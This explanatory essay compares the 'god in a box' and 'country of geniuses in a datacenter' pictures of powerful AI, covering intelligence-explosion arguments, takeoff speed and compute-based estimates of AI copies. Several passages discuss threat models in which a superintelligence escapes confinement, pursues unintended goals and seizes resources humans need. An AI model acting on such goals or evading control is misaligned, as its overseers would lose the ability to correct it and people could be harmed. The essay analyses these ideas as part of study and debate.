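# "God in a box" and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": two pictures of transformative AI and what they assume

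## Where the two phrases come from

"God in a box" and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" are informal names for two pictures of very powerful AI. The god in a box is a single machine, held by whoever built it and far more capable than any human. The country of geniuses is millions of fast copies of a system that outdoes top experts in most fields, all working at once. People who argue about the future of AI often have one of these pictures in mind without saying so, and which one they have in mind affects how soon they expect change and what they want governments to do. Many others reject both pictures and still expect AI to change society a great deal.

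### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Three older terms come up often in these arguments. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever form it takes. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy deliberately worded its definition of transformative AI to include systems that transform the world but lack many human abilities. The technology writer Jasmine Sun quotes that definition in *agi (disambiguation)*.

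AGI causes the most trouble of the three terms. According to Sun, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg brought it into use in 2002, and Goertzel wanted it partly to distinguish his subject from "narrow" AI, programs that do one job, such as reading zip codes or flagging card fraud. For years nobody needed a more precise definition, because no existing system was close to being general.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that this had stopped being true. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. People can point at a cloud from a distance and be understood, but the best AI systems are now inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. The definitions no longer coincide because AI ability is jagged, very strong at some tasks and oddly weak at others. If AI had improved evenly from the level of a preschooler to a high-school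 student to a PhD, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

Two of the definitions on Toner's list differ widely. OpenAI has defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. A machine trained on enough examples of office work might meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's. Sun also cites a report that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems capable of earning $100 billion in profits.

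*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI carries a judgement about what is worth building. OpenAI's definition measures AGI by paid work. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which the machine must walk into an average American home and make coffee, which requires a body, whereas a well-known framework from Google DeepMind leaves out physical tasks. The paper regards these as legitimate disagreements about values that people mistake for technical ones, and if it is right, more careful drafting would not settle them.

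Toner advises dropping the term and naming the milestone one cares about, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. She considers "superintelligence" fuzzy too, but far enough from present systems to be a useful pointer. Her advice is a fair test of the two pictures. Both replace an abstract threshold with something a listener can imagine, but only one came with a specification.

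### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

"A country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The essay describes what good a very capable AI might do in the first five to ten years after its arrival. Amodei disliked the term AGI, which he found imprecise and loaded with science-fiction baggage and hype, so he used "powerful AI" instead. He defined powerful AI by a list of properties, including an intellect above a Nobel Prize winner's in most relevant fields and the capacity to run as millions of copies. The phrase was his one-line summary of that list.

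Amodei had a reason to want a plain image. Earlier in the essay he complains about AI leaders who talk as if they were going to bring about the new world single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he calls it dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. A country is more ordinary than a god. It has a population and limited resources, and has to deal with the world outside its borders. The image also suited his expectations about pace. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust," he wrote, and his expectations fell between two positions he thought false: that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, and that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because data or social factors set the speed of progress.

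Anthropic soon began using the phrase in politics. After the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, a statement from Anthropic likened future AI to "an entirely new state populated by highly intelligent people". It said such AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. A month later, in response to a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) offered officials the country of geniuses as "a useful conceptual framework".

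The submission to the White House lists four properties. It now requires only that the system's intellect match a Nobel Prize winner's, and it leaves out the millions of copies and their speed. The omission is odd because the copies are what make it a country. An official who read only the submission could reasonably have taken the phrase to mean one extremely clever system, which is closer to the god in a box.

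In January 2026, Amodei repeated his original definition in full, including the copies, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and then took the metaphor literally. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He then asked what a national security adviser should worry about, and his answers ranged from the intentions of this country of geniuses to mass unemployment. He granted that the analogy was imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could lie anywhere between complete obedience and something "strange and alien".

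News coverage brought the phrase to general readers the same week. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained it as machines with Nobel-level genius across many sectors, including chemistry and engineering. Fortune (2026) led with Amodei's warning that such a system could be the most serious national security threat in a century. Within fifteen months, people were also using a phrase that had summarized what AI might do for medicine and poverty to talk about a rival power.

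### "God in a box"

"God in a box" has no known author and no agreed definition. Dan Wang, who writes about China and technology, uses it without explanation in his year-end essay, *2025 letter*. In a fairly affectionate account of how strange San Francisco has become since he lived there a decade earlier, he writes that "nerds are trying to build God in a Box" while the investor Peter Thiel gives lectures on the Antichrist. Wang says he is rooting for the city and is not sceptical of AI, but he doubts that the first builder of a superintelligence would gain a decisive lead over everyone else.

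The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow is much less friendly. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, Doctorow (2026) used "god-in-the-box" as the label in the link to his post, which he illustrated with a pixelated God rising out of a medieval machine before a crowd in religious ecstasy. The two observers disagree sharply about how much AI matters, but both used the same joke.

Similar expressions are common. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes the AI companies' goal as "summoning a digital God". Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, uses the phrase "Sand God", presumably because chips are made of silicon, which comes from sand. In a post that a blog reprinted as *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), Krier rejects the idea of a Sand God, along with the idea that AI will be a single entity arriving at a single moment.

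Sun describes an exception. In her first two years in San Francisco, she recalls, she avoided anyone who described themselves as "building the machine god", so at least some people there have used religious language about their own work, whether or not they meant it seriously. But in print, people who argue that one system could surpass all of humanity mostly write "superintelligence", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in the title of his 2014 book.

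Critics can hold Amodei to his phrase because he chose it and defined it. Nobody has done the same for "god in a box", which leaves its critics free to decide what the god can do. The word "god" suggests a being that knows everything and can do anything, but Bostrom's definition, which Sun quotes, requires only machines that "greatly exceed the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". That is an enormous claim, but it falls well short of omnipotence, so mocking the stronger version does not refute it.

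A weakness of Amodei's phrase is that "geniuses" is a flattering word for a product his company sells. He was aware of this problem in 2024, when he wrote that AI companies praising the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists".

"Box" is also ambiguous. In AI safety research, to box a system is to confine it. Envisioning's *God in a Box*, an entry in a consultancy's online glossary, describes a superintelligence kept under strict controls, with no internet access and with humans reviewing its answers before anyone acts on them. But a box can also be a piece of equipment that somebody owns. This reading fits Wang's letter better, because he is writing about what companies are building and goes on to discuss the advantage a superintelligence might give the laboratory or state that controls it.

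Confinement is about whether people can stop a machine from acting on the world, while ownership is about who gets to use it. A machine can have an owner without being confined. Amodei's powerful AI sits in a company's datacenter, but it has internet access, orders materials and directs experiments. The contrast between the two pictures depends on ownership. In both, somebody owns the machine, and the pictures differ on what it is and what it can do.

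### Ability, development and deployment

Turning either phrase into a forecast about the world requires assumptions about how capable AI will become, how quickly its developers will get it there, and how quickly everyone else will put it to use.

Amodei keeps these apart fairly well. His list of properties specifies the AI's ability. On timing, he said in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and then set the matter aside. The body of his essay is about the years after it arrives, when experiments still take time and laws and habits still slow things down. In a footnote, he says AI will probably help build better AI, but he expects a smaller effect than many readers might imagine.

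In the San Francisco conversations that Wang reports, people tend to treat the three assumptions as one. They think that once a system passes some threshold of ability, it might need only weeks or hours to become a superintelligence, and that the problems of the next decade will then no longer be interesting. Someone at a party told him to stop worrying about the future of manufacturing "because AI will solve it for us". They hardly mention deployment, as if a sufficiently able machine would take care of its own adoption.

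According to Prospect magazine, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish advances in the laboratory from building usable applications, and both of these from adoption across society. They argue that even if language models kept improving quickly, AI would still need decades to transform most fields. They have studied hospital trials of systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, and found that these systems often fail in real use. Someone who accepts their argument can agree with Amodei about how capable AI will become and how soon, and still expect 2035 to be very different from what he expects.

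## God in a box: one system far beyond human ability

The argument that a single machine could far surpass human ability is decades older than the phrase "God in a box". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published its classic form in 1965. Later versions, including Bostrom's, mostly fill in steps that Good covered briefly.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

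Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument had three steps:

1. People can build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it would surpass them.
3. So it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

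Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He added that the machine has to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote the line often leave out.

In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good gave his reasons for believing the first step. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He granted that machines might hit a ceiling and be merely very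 useful for translation and looking things up, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

Good first guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was saying only that it was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good. He was wrong about the dates, but he expected the first such machine to rely on vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's leading AI systems.

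The third step is the weakest. A machine able to design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better. If each generation adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, and there is no explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and defends a version of Good's argument, admits the gap. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good simply assumed something of this kind.

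The 1962 essay also comes close to the phrase "god in a box". If the machines gave sensible advice and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", Good wrote, "we should at last have an effective deus ex machina". He wanted only one machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would meet and decide to connect themselves together. But he also noticed that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between the god in a box and the country of geniuses.

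### Bostrom's three forms and his formula

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarizes the book's three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects and works best on tasks that can be split into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do intellectual work that other animals cannot.

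The god in a box is a quality superintelligence, while the country of geniuses combines the other two forms. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Pollock's notes reproduce, Bostrom says there may be problems that a quality superintelligence could solve and a collective one could not. No number of chimpanzees would produce a chemistry paper, however long they worked together. But he also thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so on his view Amodei's country might be a stage on the way to the god.

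Bostrom expects machines to go far beyond us because they have physical advantages. Electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, a computer need not fit inside a skull, and its owner can copy and edit its software. This makes a high ceiling plausible without showing how long a machine would take to approach it. For that, Bostrom offers a formula:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

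*Optimization power* is the effort that the developers, the rest of the world and the system itself put into making the system smarter. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. The system's intelligence rises at a rate proportional to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.

Bostrom expects the effort to grow in two stages, according to *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to his next chapter. Once a machine reaches human level, it attracts much more money and talent. Later the system passes what he calls the *crossover*, after which it does most of the work of improving itself, so every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort. If recalcitrance then stayed constant and effort grew in proportion to intelligence, intelligence would keep doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance fell, each doubling would take less time than the last.

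Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low. A project might lack only one key insight. A machine that had learned to read could quickly absorb the internet, and its owner could buy more hardware. He concludes that going from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take either minutes to days or months to years, though he does not rule out decades.

The guide's author was not persuaded, and I think the objections are good ones.

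A machine would be unlikely to reach human level without having read most of the internet, and its developers would already have bought whatever hardware helped. Developers did train large language models on much of the public web long before the models could do a researcher's job.

The crossover may also be further off than it sounds. In the guide's example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Improving a tool does little to speed up the next improvement until the tool has taken over most of its makers' work.

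The formula is true by definition, so it cannot be evidence for a fast rise. The speed depends on how its two terms behave. In Bostrom's argument, a fast rise could lead to a single dominant power. If two projects are six months apart and the rise takes ten years, they pass through the same stages at nearly the same time. If it takes a week, the leader finishes before its rival begins and may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

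### Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known recent statement of the case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Its central claim, according to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online supplement, outlines the argument that superintelligent machines would pursue goals of their own that no one intended. The machines could pursue these goals better by taking resources that people need to survive, and they would be able to build their own infrastructure and quickly make the planet uninhabitable.

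Most of this concerns the machine's goals rather than its ability. Yudkowsky once asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of Yudkowsky's premises he denied. The first was the *orthogonality thesis*, that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever machine is not automatically kind. The second was *instrumental convergence*, that a machine need not hate people to harm them, because the resources they depend on are useful for other purposes. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Yudkowsky and Soares need these premises to support the conclusion in their title, but the god in a box does not depend on them, because a machine could surpass all of humanity and still be benevolent.

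*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also assumes that the world meets the system late, in the sense that experience with weaker systems does not adequately prepare anyone for the first one strong enough to be dangerous. Adler's review describes the book's comparison with a space probe. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until the craft arrives, and by then they may have no chance to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore concede that companies have been selling a series of weaker AI systems for years.

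### Intelligence as a single quantity

Bostrom describes machine intelligence as surpassing one human and then all of humanity combined, which suggests that every mind can be ranked on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that such a scale exists. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much each goal and environment counts, and equally reasonable choices will give very different scores. They point out that if intelligence is not a single quantity, it cannot grow exponentially.

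One defense, MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, answers the computer scientist Ernest Davis by noting that Bostrom called the single dimension a simplification. Bostrom also joked about an AI with an IQ of 6,455, saying we would have no idea what it could do. Another defense, the blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, compares intelligence to strength, which is a useful shorthand even though nobody can rank every strong person exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for whatever let humans win 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years while chimpanzees won none.

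MIRI's best reply borrows a version of the argument from Chalmers that doesn't use the word "intelligence". Suppose people can build systems that program better than people do, and those systems can build even better programmers. If programming ability is correlated with other reasoning abilities, those should improve too.

The argument can therefore drop the single quantity, but it then depends on that condition. An AI might become extremely good at writing code while its understanding of biology or politics improved slowly, and MIRI lists this among the questions that matter. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view doesn't help sceptics much either, because if abilities are this uneven, a silly mistake on an easy task does not show that a system lacks outstanding general ability.

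Nor does the argument need intelligence to be unlimited. MIRI observes that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being anywhere near all-powerful.

### Thinking in place of experiment

Speed alone might be enough, according to MIRI. At a million times human speed, a group of artificial scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 250,000 years' worth in three months. But 115 years of thinking would produce 115 years of progress only if thinking were the bottleneck. MIRI grants that a discovery might require a huge particle accelerator, and that building it could then matter more than the speed of thought.

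In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a fast enough mind could replace some tests with simulation, as developers already do when they train robots. It could also find quicker tests that are just as reliable, run many rough ones in parallel, combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards, or design equipment that runs experiments faster. *Contra EY* objects that an AI depends on people to carry out its research until it has machinery of its own, and that radically new engineering can take thirty years or more to develop.

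The history of protein folding supports both sides. In 2013 Yudkowsky sketched a rapid takeoff in which an AI became smart enough to predict protein shapes and soon afterwards had its own molecular technology. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, which did little else, largely solved the prediction problem, and no rapid takeoff followed. AlphaFold replaced an enormous amount of laboratory work, but it had learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

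Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, makes a broader version of the objection in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He reduces Bostrom's case to six premises: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, many kinds of mind are possible, computers have plenty of room to improve, an artificial mind would run at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself. The fifth premise assumes that a mind that redesigned itself could start using the new design without spending years relearning what it knew. Cegłowski also doubts that intelligence leads so easily to power, and gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who could not reason an unwilling cat into a carrier.

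The cat example is easy to answer, because people do get cats into carriers and run the world that cats live in. The relearning point is harder to dismiss, although developers can now copy a trained model in full, which no teacher can do with a student. The argument for a god in a box requires only that thought replace enough experiments, in the fields that confer power, before rivals catch up. To make progress on this question, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* sensibly suggests choosing a specific technology, specifying the AI and its equipment, and estimating how long development would take.

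### The oracle and the box

Good called his machines oracles, and Bostrom defined an oracle as an AI that only answers questions. The reading group's *Superintelligence 15* compares the oracle with two alternatives from Bostrom's book. A *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a *sovereign* acts on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-term goals. The oracle fits the phrase "god in a box" best, because somebody owns it and it affects the world only through its answers.

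Yudkowsky's old objection is that an oracle would be less passive than it looks. To produce a superintelligent answer, a machine has to choose what to learn and how to think, and he regards making those choices as already pursuing a goal. Bostrom adds that people could misuse an oracle even if it worked as intended.

Companies, however, now sell agents that browse the web, write and run software, and carry out long tasks for their users. In Bostrom's terms, these agents are closer to genies, and they become more like sovereigns as users let them work longer without instructions. The reading group had already pointed out in 2014 that closely supervised systems may struggle to compete with more autonomous ones, because human approval takes time and money.

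The argument that one system could far exceed human ability doesn't depend on keeping that system in a box. Good's three steps apply equally to a machine with internet access, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the builders to lose control anyway. Many of the people who take the possibility of such a system most seriously are also the least confident that anyone could contain it.

### A quick rise in one place

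El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. He writes that attempts at self-improvement made modest gains over a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers devised every major advance in model design from 2023 to 2025. He adds that research spending rose from $52 billion a year to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

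The exam figures prove little, because nobody can score above 100% and gains have to shrink as models near the top, however quickly they are improving in other ways. El Louadi's account of who does the research is also dated, because AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. His better point is that progress has followed smooth curves as developers added computing power, with no sudden break. Bostrom's defenders can reply that they expect the break only after the crossover. That reply is consistent, but it means smooth progress today is hardly evidence against their view, and it gives an undecided reader little help in deciding.

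Even a fast rise might not happen in one place. Yudkowsky argues that knowledge leaks across borders, which keeps the country with the most knowledge from pulling ever further ahead. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzees. For AI, he describes two extremes. In a *local* takeoff, a few secretive projects build systems too different to share improvements, one project finds a crucial method, and its seven-day lead grows into one the others cannot close. In a *global* takeoff, many similar systems trade improvements, and those that fall behind catch up easily.

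Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected very large returns from self-improvement, and partly because the AI systems of 2013 were so varied. The second reason has weakened, since the leading laboratories now mostly build the same broad kind of neural network, but the first is still a serious argument. In an example Yudkowsky considers too extreme to be plausible, a simple trick produces superintelligence within five seconds, and no rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds. The example shows how speed can make up for the absence of the other conditions. The slower the rise, the more the god in a box depends on secrecy and on discoveries that rivals cannot copy.

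Without a local takeoff, the argument no longer supports a single godlike system, but people could still end up far behind the machines. In Yudkowsky's global version, the machines improve by trading with one another, and human brains cannot easily install the improvements.

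## Country of geniuses in a datacenter: millions of expert copies

In Amodei's picture, each member of the country is somewhat better than a top human expert, and most of the country's power comes from numbers and speed, so no single machine has to far surpass all of humanity. How much the country can accomplish depends partly on the copies themselves and partly on how long they have to wait for things to happen in the rest of the world.

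### The definition, property by property

Amodei names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing among the fields in which the model must outdo Nobel Prize winners. It should be able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. No living laureate can do all of that, so each copy is more like a university faculty than a single professor. In a footnote, Amodei grants that intelligence may be a collection of separate abilities but leaves that debate for another time.

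The model can use whatever a person working from home can use: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. Amodei also requires, without emphasizing it, that the model do all this with more skill than the most capable humans in the world. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design robots and equipment for its own use.

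The AI in this picture can also work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when a sensible employee would. In January 2026, Amodei cited an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Tasks that take several weeks are still much longer, and an employer would want more than 50% reliability.

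The remaining properties make the model a country of experts rather than a single one. The hardware used to train the model can run millions of copies of it, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can do unrelated jobs or work together, and their owner can give some of them extra training for particular tasks.

Amodei based his range of speeds on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. The range is reasonable for reading and drafting, but it measures how fast a system produces text, and a biologist spends much of the week on work other than reading and writing.

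### Why one model can become millions

Educating one human expert takes decades. A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as the hardware allows. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly use tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, to train a leading model, but only a few dozen to run each instance. If training takes 30,000 chips and running each instance takes 30, the training cluster can run 1,000 instances.

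Batching explains part of the gap between a thousand instances and millions of copies. The chips can apply the model's parameters to many requests at once, so one instance can serve many users. If each instance handled 300 agents, the same cluster would run 300,000. Amodei was also thinking of the much larger clusters he expected companies to have by about 2027.

Others have made similar guesses. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 to run in parallel and 30 million of GPT-6. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which suggested perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" once AGI arrived. Epoch AI's newer *Economic impact of AI* estimates, based on chip memory, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient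 open models.

Amodei's 2026 thought experiment uses a population of 50 million, which falls inside that range. But the range covers AI chips in general, whoever owns them, while Amodei's country is in one datacenter. He did not derive the number. He wrote only "millions" in his definition, and he introduced the 50 million with the word "say". The headline of Fortune's account, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (2026), attributed the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners to "every AI cluster", a much stronger claim than Amodei made.

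A large population of AIs may also be unable to do most jobs. In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI already had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI explained that people could do many other tasks that the AI of the time could not do with any amount of computing.

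### What 50 million copies add up to

By simple multiplication, fifty million copies, each working at ten times human speed, do the work of 500 million experts. If anything, this is too low, because the copies can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Counting the extra hours would bring the total to 2.1 billion.

Amodei's figures for speed do not quite agree. His definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed. Later in the same 2026 essay, he writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and in the same sentence he gives the country ten cognitive actions for each of ours, the bottom of his original range. The figure of ten may allow for delays, but he doesn't say so.

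The total falls when the copies repeat one another's work. Fifty million copies of one model, given the same problem and documents, will tend to start with the same idea, whereas fifty million people with different upbringings and teachers will bring different ones. If half of the copies' work duplicates what other copies have done, the total drops from 500 million to 250 million. This matters a great deal if they are all trying to cure the same disease, but hardly at all for routine work such as preparing 50 million separate tax returns.

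Waiting usually costs more. Suppose a job takes a human ten hours, of which five go on thinking and five on waiting for a machine to finish. A copy that thinks ten times faster does its thinking in half an hour and then waits the same five hours. The job takes 5.5 hours, so the copy is 1.8 times as fast as the human. In general:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)*

Here *w* is the share of the human's time spent waiting, and *s* is how many times faster the copy thinks. The table applies the formula to 50 million copies that think ten times faster than people. The shares are illustrative, because the true ones vary by job.

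| Share of the job spent waiting | Speed-up | Equivalent human experts | If half the work is duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 500 million | 250 million |
| 10% | 5.3 | 263 million | 132 million |
| 50% | 1.8 | 91 million | 45 million |
| 90% | 1.1 | 55 million | 27 million |

Faster thinking does not help much after a certain point. If half the job is spent waiting, copies that think ten times faster than people do the work of 91 million experts, and copies that think a hundred times faster do the work of 99 million.

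The country's total output need not fall nearly as far as the table suggests if there is plenty of other work. A copy waiting for an experiment can work on something else, or its owner can use the chips to run another copy. But each project still takes just as long, so the geniuses could run a thousand drug programs at once and still have to wait years for each one.

The multiplier therefore depends on the job. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that 6.8 million digital employees could match the output of 68 to 680 million people in code and documents. In ordinary desktop software, with its menus and loading times, it estimates that they would be no faster than people and possibly slower. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7% of the tasks and humans 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

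The copies also compete with training and experiments for chips. Amodei imagines a company "repurposing" the hardware that trained the model, but chips that are running the copies can't also train the next model. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, has the leading company use only 5 to 10% of its computing power to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If the 50 million copies were limited to a similar share, there would be 2.5 to 5 million of them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory whose digital researchers had no better ideas than its best humans should run none of them, because experiments are the scarce resource. That conclusion is reasonable for AI research but much less so for law or accounting, where testing an idea doesn't require a supercomputer.

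However, Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly thirteenfold a year. If that continued, the same budget would pay for thirteen times as many equally capable copies a year later. Many of the deductions above would soon stop mattering, though the waiting would remain.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei recognizes that his country of geniuses would spend a lot of time waiting, and he borrows an idea from economics to describe the problem. Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine and everything else the same. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei proposes asking about the *marginal returns to intelligence* in the same way, meaning how much more gets done when intelligence increases and everything else stays the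 same. This depends on what else the task needs, and he lists five things that can run short or get in the way.

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells divide and animals age at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Greater intelligence can reduce the number of steps, but it probably can't eliminate them all.

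Some fields lack data. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that a superintelligent physicist would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Other problems have what he calls intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so measuring the starting point more accurately does little to extend a useful forecast. If an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten days.

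Constraints from humans include laws, habits, and the behavior of governments. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear has held back good inventions such as nuclear power, supersonic flight, and elevators. Finally, physical laws impose limits, since nothing travels faster than light and computing needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. For example, instead of waiting for animal experiments, the geniuses might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. He thinks they will achieve little at first, then gradually find ways around the obstacles, though never around the laws of physics. This framework is sensible, but it doesn't specify how quickly that will happen, and two people who accept all five limits can still disagree about the speed by a factor of a hundred.

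Someone who believes in the god in a box will also ask why the country would stay at genius level for a decade. Amodei answers that the same five limits will reduce the effect of self-improvement. He expected some readers to find his forecast tame and advised them to "touch grass".

### The compressed 21st century

Amodei trained as a biologist, and biology is the field for which he gives numerical estimates. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of them are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing or new kinds of microscope. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress, an outcome he calls the "compressed 21st century".

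He gives three reasons for expecting a tenfold increase. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Finally, successful projects are often small and scrappy, so a lack of money probably wasn't what held discoveries back.

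The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. A scientist with one famous discovery can more easily get funding and good students, which would also help with a second. Amodei mentions that mRNA vaccines had little scientific support for years. In that case, somebody already had the idea but lacked colleagues who believed in it. Ten million more people with good ideas would not obviously have helped, unless some of them also decided which research to fund.

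Amodei considers a hundredfold increase and mostly rejects it, because experiments take time and some must follow others. He says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years in one. Taken literally, these claims contradict each other, since 1,000 years of progress in a decade would require at least 100 years of progress in some single year. He probably means that the first results will take a while however many geniuses are working, and that many could then arrive together.

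Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If AI produces drugs with large, obvious effects, he thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic.

The results he hopes for include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He supports the cancer figure by noting that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would eliminate most cancer within the century. That rate would cut deaths by about 87% in 100 years, which is consistent with "most", but a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years.

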